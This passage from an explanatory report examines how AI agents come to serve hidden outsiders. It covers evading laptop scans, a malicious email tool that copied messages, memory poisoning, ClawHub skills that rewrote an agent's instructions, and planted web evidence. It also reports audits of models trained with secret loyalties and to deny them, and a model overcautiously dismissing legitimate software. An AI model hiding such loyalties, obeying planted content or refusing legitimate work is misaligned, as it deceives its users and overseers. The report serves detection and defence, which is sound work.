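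Timing matters more than any of these factors, because Agent Detector often identifies the service behind a connection from a temporary record that Windows keeps of the names it has recently looked up. Connections to Anthropic remain identifiable because it has network addresses reserved for its service, but OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and OpenRouter share theirs with unrelated sites. In a separate six-minute experiment, the program could not identify connections to OpenAI after 55 seconds, or to any of the four after 295 seconds.

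If a home-made agent opens one connection to OpenAI and holds it for an hour, the connection is identifiable for only a minute, unless another program looks up the same name. An hourly scan therefore has roughly a 1 in 60 chance of identifying it. For the other three services, the chance is at most about 1 in 12.

Agents that connect only now and then are also hard to catch. Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals while it was working and detected it 15 times, even though it used Anthropic's easily recognized addresses. Continuously logging DNS lookups and new processes should catch more of these agents, but Canale and Soulis did not test this.

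### Agents that the scan cannot reach

Agent Detector missed three other test agents entirely. One reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue, one ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and one ran in a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. Agent Detector also can't find agents hosted by a cloud provider, because they leave no trace on the laptop, and it ignores connections from web browsers, leaving those to the firm's network controls.

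Canale and Soulis designed the program for well-intentioned employees who do not hide their agents. They accept that a determined user with administrator rights could defeat it by switching off the scheduled scan. They advise firms to remove those rights and to investigate any laptop that has not reported for more than a day.

The easiest way for a hidden operator to evade a scan is to run the agent on another computer. A North Korean worker who controls a company laptop from abroad, through a laptop farm, can run a model on a private machine and type or paste the results into the laptop. A scan of the laptop might find the remote-control software, but not the AI. The accounts in Anthropic's 2025 investigation came to light through public reporting and intelligence shared between companies, not through employers' scans.

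A firm has even less to examine when a contractor works entirely on private equipment. The pump manufacturer could scan every computer it owns without finding the agent that its consultant used to rank bids. It would have to require the consultant to disclose any agents used for the work, and check the answer against what the consultant delivers and who pays for it.

Scanning company laptops will therefore mostly find agents whose users aren't trying hard to hide them. These scans are still useful, because an unapproved agent can expose company data even if its user means no harm. But a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that no worker is running an agent for an outsider.

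### Whose agent is it?

Most employees who conceal their use of AI probably want to save time or avoid a conversation with the IT department. In a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots, but secrecy is still too common to be much evidence of disloyalty.

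When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge, and it repeats the notice at later scans until it no longer detects the agent. This may be enough for an employee who only wanted to write code faster, especially if the firm offers a way to register approved agents. But the notice would also warn a worker acting for an outsider, and that worker could then move the agent to a private computer.

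The program has a silent mode, but the law may limit its use. Canale and Soulis note that French employers must tell staff about a monitoring device before it collects information about them. A firm can tell all staff about the monitoring in advance without alerting each person to each finding.

An investigator trying to learn whom an agent serves can start with the account it uses. A company account, an employee's personal account and an account in a stranger's name would each need a different explanation. Agent Detector records that an access key is present but does not store the key itself, so its report will not show which account the agent uses.

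The account holder may not be the person running the agent. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole access keys from its customers and used them to run their own agents, in one campaign for a month. The activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. If an employee's key is used heavily when that employee is not working, theft is as plausible an explanation as a secret second employer.

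The next step is to find out who pays for the agent and who pays the worker. An employee who pays for a personal subscription probably bought it for convenience, but a subscription paid for by an unknown company needs explaining. AI tools are cheap and often free, though, so the worker's income is usually more revealing. The AI bill could look ordinary both in the North Korean cases, where the wages went abroad through other people's bank accounts, and in the pump maker's case, where the foundry paid the consultant a commission.

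The investigator also needs to know where the agent's output goes and who else receives the material it reads. Copies in a stranger's storage account do not fit ordinary use. Code that goes only into the firm's own repository does, but this does not clear the worker, because a fraudulent worker who wants to keep the salary will also deliver code to the firm.

Employees may not know where their data ends up. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers believed that Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering. An employee using Kimi at that time could have unknowingly misinformed the firm about who was processing its documents.

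A scan might find the same unapproved coding agent on three developers' laptops. The first developer pays for it personally and uses it only on the firm's code. The second uses one account for both the firm's work and another full-time job. The third lets someone outside the firm write the agent's instructions and receive a copy of its work each evening. All three have broken the rules, but only the third is running an agent for an undisclosed principal, and the scan could give the same result for each.

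## How can tools, memory or instructions turn a firm's own agent?

A firm may know exactly which agents it runs and who pays for them, and still have one that works partly for an outsider. The outsider can arrange this by changing something the agent relies on, such as a tool, a stored memory or the web pages it reads, without training a loyalty into the model.

### Why an agent may obey what it reads

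A language model receives one long sequence of text that contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, saved memories, tool descriptions and the document to be summarized. Markers show where each part begins. Developers train models to give a document less authority than the operator, but models sometimes fail to apply what they learned.

The habit is hard to learn because the right answer depends on context. A model that reads "please confirm by Friday" in a letter has to work out whether the request is meant for it, its user or someone else, and prompt injection exploits this uncertainty. The model cannot ignore every instruction in a document, since users often ask agents to follow an installation guide or a checklist.

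The text can also come from a tool or a "skill". Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawHub Security Signals* that tool servers describe their tools in ordinary language, and that agents may treat those descriptions as instructions. Skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. When a skill looks relevant, the agent loads its full text and follows it. The agent correctly treats this text as instructions, because whoever installed the skill wanted the agent to follow the text, perhaps without having read it.

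An outsider can also leave the model's judgement alone and change the code of a tool.

### The email tool that copied every message

Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as password resets and receipts. Its staff wrote a tool server that lets AI agents send mail through Postmark, and made the code public on GitHub. A developer with the username phanpak copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library from which programmers install JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with this package and had not published its own server on npm.

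The first fifteen versions of the email tool did what users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, said the address appeared to belong to giftshop.club, another of the developer's projects. When an agent used the tool to send a message, the tool sent it and reported success. The model had not followed a false instruction, so even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would have leaked the same emails.

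If the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent had used this tool, the outsider would have received every question and decision the agent emailed to the foundries. The agent's rankings would have stayed honest, so a review of its choices would have found nothing wrong.

Koi's software, which monitors packages for new behaviour, flagged version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then examined the package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25, 2025. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail. A day after the report, a public database of malicious packages added an entry for the tool, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which also gives 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

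The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the postmark-mcp package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, which would put all fifteen clean versions within about two days. Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months and then become malicious, but these dates suggest a quicker change. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advises users to assume exposure from mid-September, which fits the reported dates. If these dates are right, users had hardly any record of reliable service to judge by. They probably trusted Postmark's name, the high version number and a developer profile that looked genuine.

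Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 a day is a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organization, and that each of these 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, including the clean versions, and one user can account for several. The developer's purpose is also unknown. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes two possibilities, a broad collection of emails and a search for one person's mail, and says outsiders will probably never learn which it was.

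Anyone could have found the new line by comparing version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15, and a firm that did so before updating would have prevented the theft. A firm's administrators could also have seen the same unfamiliar recipient on every message in the logs of sent mail. Monitoring recipients would have exposed the theft on the first day, though only after some messages had leaked. The employee who gave the agent its task would have seen only that the email had been sent. Semgrep adds that a firm could have avoided the problem by installing Postmark's genuine version from GitHub.

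### Memories planted by a button

Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store planted instructions or claims that influence later conversations. The best documented examples are the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026. These buttons prefill a prompt with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember a company as a trusted source.

The assistant receives such a request as if the user had typed it, unlike a command hidden in a document, so even a model that ranks its instructions correctly could obey it. Microsoft also describes memory poisoning through hidden text in files and through requests that users are tricked into pasting, but the method its researchers saw in use was the buttons.

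The 31 companies behind the prompts came from 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The most aggressive prompts tried to store complete marketing copy, including product features. One prompt promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with a well-known one. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, including an npm package called CiteMET, whose makers advertise them as a way to build "presence in AI memory". A marketing department can add one of these tools to its website without knowing how to hack.

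Neither the user nor rival suppliers can see the resulting commercial favouritism. A planted memory carries no label such as "Sponsored", and the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. If a later comparison puts the favoured product first, nothing in the answer links that ranking to the button.

Microsoft's count of links in emails does not measure how often this works. Measuring that would require knowing how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the memory, and how many later recommendations changed as a result. More than 31 companies have probably tried this, since many people see such buttons on websites and never receive them by email.

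A firm's security team can look for the links. Microsoft published searches that scan email, Teams messages and click records for AI-assistant links that contain words such as "remember" or "authoritative". Some results will be innocent, because a colleague may share a prompt that uses the same words.

Reviewing the stored memories is a more direct check, and it works however the entry got there. The user of an assistant can open its settings and delete any company they did not choose to add. An agent that works unattended has no such user, so someone in the pump maker's purchasing department would have to read the agent's memory periodically. This is much easier if the system records where each entry came from. Comparing software versions would not help, because the software has not changed, and neither would monitoring where the agent sends data, because no data leaves the firm.

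### How many add-ons in ClawHub were malicious?

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, chat and financial accounts. Its users can add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026 anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish there.

Published counts of malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace differ widely. In early February, Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then available and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from one campaign that it named ClawHavoc. By February 16, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count to 824. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites the security company Antiy, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a statement by Cisco that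 over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20 per cent of the marketplace. That percentage would require a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 when Koi reported a similar count.

Other researchers found far fewer. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, assessed 2,556 skills against a published list of security risks and identified 49 as likely malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) describes 76 cases that its researchers confirmed by hand, out of a total of 3,984 according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, released the marketplace's own verdicts for May 31, which label 206 of 67,453 skills malicious.

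| Source | Basis of the count | Malicious | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | Whole marketplace, copies included | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16, 2026 | Whole marketplace, copies included | 824 | over 10,700 | about 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Judged likely malicious | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% |
| *Technical Report* | Confirmed by hand, copies included | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
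| Koc and colleagues, May 31, 2026 | Automated verdict | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

Copies explain much of the difference. Attackers repeatedly uploaded the same skill under slightly different names. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills and found that two accounts had published 81 per cent of them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed the duplicates from this collection, which left 193 skills, and confirmed malicious intent in 148 of them. Koi's first audit and *ClawdPwned* covered similar numbers of skills, so the growth of the marketplace cannot account for the gap between them. The mass uploads might account for it, since Koi would have counted only six malicious skills without the ClawHavoc campaign.

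About 2 per cent is the most reasonable estimate of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious in early 2026. *ClawdPwned* bases its figure on a defined set of skills and a public list of risks, and the cases confirmed by hand in the *Technical Report* give the same share. The match is partly luck, because the report's team did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged. The lower figure for May dates from after ClawHub began screening skills, and it relies on a language model's classifications, which people have not checked. The same model labelled another 25,504 skills "suspicious". *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, but its sample came from two other marketplaces.

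### What the malicious skills did

Most of the malicious skills stole passwords in a fairly conventional way. In 607 of the 703 cases, according to Guo and colleagues, the skill claimed to need an extra program, which was the malware. It reached the computer through the agent or its user. The thieves gained access to the computer but had little interest in the agent's advice or decisions.

Only 12 of the 703 skills attacked the agent's goals or instructions. One contained a script that rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that its purpose was to serve a named outsider. Another changed the agent's configuration so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. *ClawdPwned* describes a further skill that filled the agent's memory with material the attacker controlled.

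The clearest case of a hidden commercial interest is money-radar, a skill that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found while studying ClawHub from February to May 2026. The skill offered to compare brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it first made the agent download a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher had chosen. Every product had a referral link that identified the publisher, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use those links. The user received what looked like expert advice, while the publisher could earn a commission and change the list at any time.

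Anyone who read the skill's text before installing it could have seen the instruction about links. Comparing versions of the skill would have missed later changes to the product list, because the list was on another server and the skill itself stayed the same. Network records showed a connection to that server on every use. Unit 42 recommends checking such connections against the skill's documentation. This matters here because a comparison service has legitimate reasons to download current prices. An investigator would also have to open the downloaded list and find out who earned money from the links.

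The destination of an agent's traffic reveals more when the agent is sending out private data. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that passed financial queries through an attacker's server, including details that identified the user's portfolio. Another skill in Unit 42's study, letssendit, made agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. In that case, the payment record would show which wallet received the money.

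Marketplaces scan skills automatically, but all five malicious skills in Unit 42's study were still available when its researchers found them. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, most written by researchers for such tests. The best scanner in use at a marketplace missed 4.9 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8 per cent of the harmless ones. If 20 skills in 1,000 are malicious, a scanner with those error rates would catch about 19 of them and flag about 174 harmless ones.

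Commercial steering is especially hard for scanners to find. Guo and colleagues tested scanners on skills that insert biased or false content into an agent's answers, and two of the stronger scanners caught only about a third. Harmless skills also tell the agent what role to play and how to answer, so a scanner has to judge whether an instruction serves the advertised task. Sentry's scanner, the most sensitive in the study, caught more than 91 per cent of each type of attack but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills.

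### Fake evidence instead of instructions

A seller can also influence a firm's agent without touching its tools or memory, by publishing web pages that the agent finds and believes. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) measured this with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each paired with a product or service that an imaginary attacker wanted to promote. Thirteen models answered the questions using stored Google results in which the researchers had replaced one to three entries with manipulated ones. Each model also answered every question once with the genuine results. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the promoted product or service.

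On average, 13.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, ranging from zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash. Success also varied widely by method. Instructions hidden in a page worked 0.3 per cent of the time, a single page made to look like an institution's worked 14.2 per cent of the time, and three seemingly independent sources that agreed worked 24.8 per cent of the time. The most effective method was a chain in which a supposed authority praised the product, a review cited the authority and a forum post cited both. It worked 37.2 per cent of the time.

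The tested models had largely learned to refuse commands in web pages, but many still accepted planted evidence. Further tests on Gemini 3 Flash suggest that it treated the number of sources as a sign of reliability without checking whether they were independent. Repeating the same page made almost no difference, but when the pages appeared to come from different sources, the attack's success rate rose from 39 per cent with one source to 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three.

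These percentages apply only when the attacker has already got the pages into the top search results, so the rate on the open web will be lower. An AI model judged the answers, although a second model from another company agreed with it on a sample. But the success rate leaves out partial effects, and 15 per cent of the citation-chain attacks that failed still moved the answer noticeably towards the promoted product.

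Chen and colleagues tested a standard security warning in the agent's instructions on three models. The warning lowered the attack success rate for all three, but unevenly. The rate fell from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Manipulated pages can also lead an agent to a malicious add-on. In 18 trials, the researchers planted three sources that recommended an invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the skill in 17 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But Claude was too cautious in a related test with genuine search results, where it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills in 8 of 10 cases.

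An agent fooled by a fake review is still trying to serve its user, so it isn't disloyal, but the outcome for the pump manufacturer could be the same as if it were. If the purchasing agent researches foundries online, a few websites that praise one foundry could move that foundry up the agent's ranking. Nobody would have tampered with the agent's tools or memory, and its network records would show only ordinary searches.

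The evidence would be in the pages the agent read, which the manufacturer could examine only if it had kept copies or a list of addresses. A buyer could check who published each page, how old the sites are and whether they all rely on one source. The buyer could also rerun the comparison without the doubtful pages, much as the researchers did with their genuine results. If the foundry repeatedly fell from first place to fourth, the pages had probably caused the ranking, though the buyer would still have to find out who paid for them.

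## Can model audits find a loyalty trained into the model?

A buyer at the pump manufacturer might remove the doubtful web pages, clear the agent's memory and check every tool, and find that the agent still puts the same foundry first. Someone may then have trained the model itself to favour the foundry. An auditor can look for this using only the model's input and output text, which is called a black-box audit, or can also use the numbers the model computes in between, which is called a white-box audit.

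Nobody has a collection of models with real secret loyalties on which to test these methods, so researchers build model organisms, models with a deliberately added flaw, and count how often an audit finds the flaw. All the detection rates in this section come from such models.

### How a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor

Much of the research on hidden behaviour in models concerns backdoors, which tie a fixed trigger to a fixed response. An accounting model with a backdoor might approve any invoice that contains a certain string of characters. A model with a secret loyalty serves a fixed beneficiary, but when and how it does so can vary.

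*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes this variation along two dimensions. One is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a single password to every conversation. The other is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one prescribed action to whatever would help the principal most.

A loyalty can have a broad trigger but a narrow range of actions, or the reverse. A purchasing model might look for the foundry's name in every task but always respond the same way, such as by adding two points to the foundry's delivery score. An auditor who noticed this once could easily reproduce it. Another model might behave normally until an order exceeds a million dollars, then misread a rival's delivery date, leak a rival's price or rewrite the specification to suit the foundry. That loyalty would be hard to trigger, and each of its actions could pass for an ordinary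 mistake.

Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods can produce the broadest kind of loyalty. Researchers have so far built only narrow ones.

Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views was also fairly narrow. An auditor could have measured it by counting how often the model looked up the opinions of Musk and of other public figures. But those counts couldn't have shown whether anyone at xAI intended the behavior. Evidence of intent would be in training records and internal messages.

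### Auditing models loyal to a politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned openly available Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. In other conversations they behaved like normal assistants.

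The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of 200 suitable test conversations at each size. But it appeared in at most 1 conversation in 100 when the extremist supported a different politician, and in at most 1 in 40 when the condition about extreme views was missing. An AI judge classified the conversations. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with five, all false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

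They then audited the models as if they knew less than they did. At the lowest of five levels, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the highest, both the politician's name and the activation condition. At every level they tried five static techniques, meaning prepared prompts that do not adapt to the model's answers:

- They asked the model directly whom it served.
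- They wrote the opening words of its answer, so that it had to continue a sentence such as "My loyalty is to".
- They did the same in what looked like a private scratchpad.
- They removed the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text.
- They let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Each technique produced 30 replies per model and level, or 150 across all five. The table gives the share of those 150 that revealed the loyalty.

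| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The most discouraging result is for auditors who knew only the activation condition, because they knew exactly what kind of user to imitate. Strict scoring may explain part of this result. A reply had to name the right politician, condition and behaviour, so a vague admission of loyalty to "a political figure" counted as a miss.

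Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models under pressure often invent secret objectives that nobody trained into them. Even with these rules, the AI judge flagged 106 replies across all the models they audited, and a human check confirmed only 71. A real auditor would not have the correct answer to help tell true admissions from inventions.

The true rates in the first three rows may not be zero. A result of 0 in 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, so an auditor who asked thousands of questions might get a few genuine admissions, but they would be mixed in with many false ones.

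Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that adapts during a conversation. It had 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels. When Petri had both the name and the condition, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, depending on the model's size.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no trained loyalty, gave answers similar to the trained model's in 70 per cent of its conversations. Small models are poor at refusing harmful requests from anyone. An auditor who saw only the trained model's answers could therefore have mistaken this general weakness for loyalty, or the reverse.

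Comparing politicians was more informative. With full knowledge of the condition, Lamerton and Roger ran the static techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model using the real principal's name and the names of four other politicians. The loyalty appeared in 18 per cent of replies about the real principal and 4 to 8 per cent of replies about each of the others. With 50 replies per name, the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Petri's scores for the same model also separated the real principal from the others on three of four measures.

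An auditor who does not know the principal could in theory repeat such comparisons for every candidate, but each candidate would need testing under each possible condition. With 100 candidates, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. The list of likely candidates is long for a government buying a general-purpose model but much shorter for the pump manufacturer, which knows which foundries bid for its orders.

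### How far these results apply

The loyalty was less reliable in Petri's improvised conversations than in the prepared tests. Three other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on more diluted data, showed it in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations, even when Petri was given full information. The audits therefore failed partly because the loyalty rarely appeared outside familiar situations, which left auditors little to observe. That unreliability would also make the loyalty less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but might also give auditors more chances to see it.

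The experiment also tested chat models that gave blatantly harmful advice, not agents doing office work. This probably made the audits easier in one respect, since nobody would mistake encouragement of political violence for good service. If the pump maker's agent ranked the foundry first, an auditor could read the disloyal recommendation and find it sensible. But a purchasing loyalty only benefits the foundry if it affects ordinary orders, so the pump maker would have dozens or hundreds of real decisions to examine, whereas an auditor looking for a loyalty that only extremists activate has to invent the right situation first.

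### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data instead of the models. They prepared mixtures in which 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the conversations were planted examples of the loyalty and the rest were ordinary chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it would be as training data.

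At the highest share of planted data, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were planted, compared with three of five at the middle share and one of three at the lowest. On average, 100 conversations from these mixtures contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted ones, so the top rating picked out roughly a third to a half of them. These counts are too small to show how quickly the method gets worse as planted data becomes rarer, but an inspector needs only one convincing example to start an investigation.

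The examples were easy to recognize. The forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes one in which the assistant gives practical guidance for political violence. It argues that such a conversation has no innocent explanation in training data of this kind. Two ordinary conversations in the most diluted mixture also got the top rating because they contained explicit material, but a human reader could have dismissed them quickly.

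Training a loyalty to a foundry would require much duller examples. A conversation in which an assistant praises one supplier's punctuality looks like normal business, so an inspector would probably have to notice that the assistant favors the same supplier too often across thousands of conversations. Kwon and colleagues also warn that training data can pass on a trait without visibly referring to it, in which case even a careful reader would find nothing.

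Planted data can train in a loyalty even when it makes up a small share of the training data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of suitable conversations at the three shares, with no clear decline as the share got smaller. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can make a hidden behaviour stronger.

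Usually only the company that developed the model can inspect its original training data, though any company that later fine-tuned the model can inspect the data for that stage. A customer such as the pump manufacturer normally has neither set of data.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A test of one loyalty to one politician is weak evidence about audits in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of hidden behaviour in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and opposing AI regulation. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They produced each behaviour with four training recipes, making 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

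The auditor was another AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues announced that an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in about 37 per cent of audits, and that agents with the best tools succeeded in over 50 per cent. They later found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The table gives some of the revised results, averaged over all the models.

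| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the auditor needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat access | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri's standard tests | Ordinary chat access | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |
| Batches of pre-written answer openings | Control over how an answer starts | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | Control over whose turn the model writes | 53.2% |
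| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | Access without the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use techniques that failed for Lamerton and Roger when the auditor did not know the principal. The improvement came from automating these techniques in batches, with a second model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and gave the auditing agent the results. When the agent had to write its own text for the model to continue, or its own answer openings, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

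One of the 14 behaviours shows how this can expose favouritism. Models with this behaviour gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model in the ordinary way rarely noticed, because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. But when the tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic, probably because it had seen such users in training. The agent then introduced itself as an employee of different AI companies and compared the answers. For two of the four training recipes, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

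The pump manufacturer's supplier could similarly have the model write hundreds of imaginary requests from purchasing managers and check whether one foundry's name kept turning up. This might reveal a loyalty to a company nobody had thought to suspect.

### What the averages leave out

A success rate of 58 per cent does not mean that auditors would find 58 per cent of secret loyalties, because some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every reply and are easy to find in ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues list the loyalty to Russia among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out. It was also one of the six behaviours they used to tune their tools, so even a good result on it would overstate how well the tools find loyalties their designers had never seen.

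The training recipe mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained with the easiest recipe to audit and 22.2 per cent on those trained with the hardest. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of audits for two of the recipes, but on the hardest one no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real auditor would not know which recipe an attacker had used, and the attacker could choose one that is difficult to audit.

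The scoring was also generous, because it allowed the agent ten guesses. In a company, someone would have to follow up each one. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Sheshadri and colleagues observed that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the agent to reach the right answer. They found three reasons for this:

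- **Agents neglected useful tools.** In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Others wrote answer openings that the model would have chosen anyway, which revealed nothing.
- **Some tools distracted the agent.** Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat alone. In half of those audits, the agent used its questions to test ideas taken from the reports. Pushing a model's internal state towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.
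- **Agents misread the evidence.** One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery.

Misreading a tool's output is the most serious of these problems when looking for an undisclosed principal. Suppose a tool shows that a purchasing model often mentions delivery times when it discusses one foundry. The investigator might conclude that the model favors punctual suppliers, and never check whether it says the same about a rival with identical delivery dates.

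Neglect and distraction should be easier to fix. Claude Haiku 4.5 was small even when it came out in 2025, and current models are far more capable investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But better models may also get better at hiding what they have learned, and none of these experiments tested a current frontier model.

### Looking inside the model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it chooses the next word. White-box auditors look for patterns in these activations. According to Kwon and colleagues, auditors searching for a secret loyalty should look for signs that a specific entity has more weight in the model's decisions than similar entities do.

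An auditor could submit the same bid to the pump manufacturer's model under the names of ten foundries and record the activations each time. If nine names had little effect and the tenth moved the model strongly towards a high score, the auditor would have reason to suspect a loyalty to that foundry, even if the model's written reasons never mentioned the name.

Ordinary knowledge can produce a similar pattern. A model's training data contains far more about a famous manufacturer than about a small foundry, so the famous name will affect its activations more. The auditor has to distinguish knowledge of a company from loyalty to it, which Kwon and colleagues expect to be difficult. They also suspect that the narrowest loyalties leave weaker traces, because they may be little more than a learned association between a trigger and a response.

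In AuditBench, tools that read a model's activations helped in some cases. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features with readable labels, raised this to 8 by pointing the agent towards AI governance. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the batch tools, which don't need access to activations, each reached 15.

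Across all behaviours, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest recipe from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On two harder recipes, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents with ordinary chat.

Auditors had more success in earlier experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a contest in which three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden objective in a model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave AI agents the same task in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving it. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their loyal models but recommend that others do so.

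### Training a model to describe itself

A newer white-box method makes the suspect model describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single small add-on that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this add-on to another copy whose behaviour is unknown and ask the same questions.

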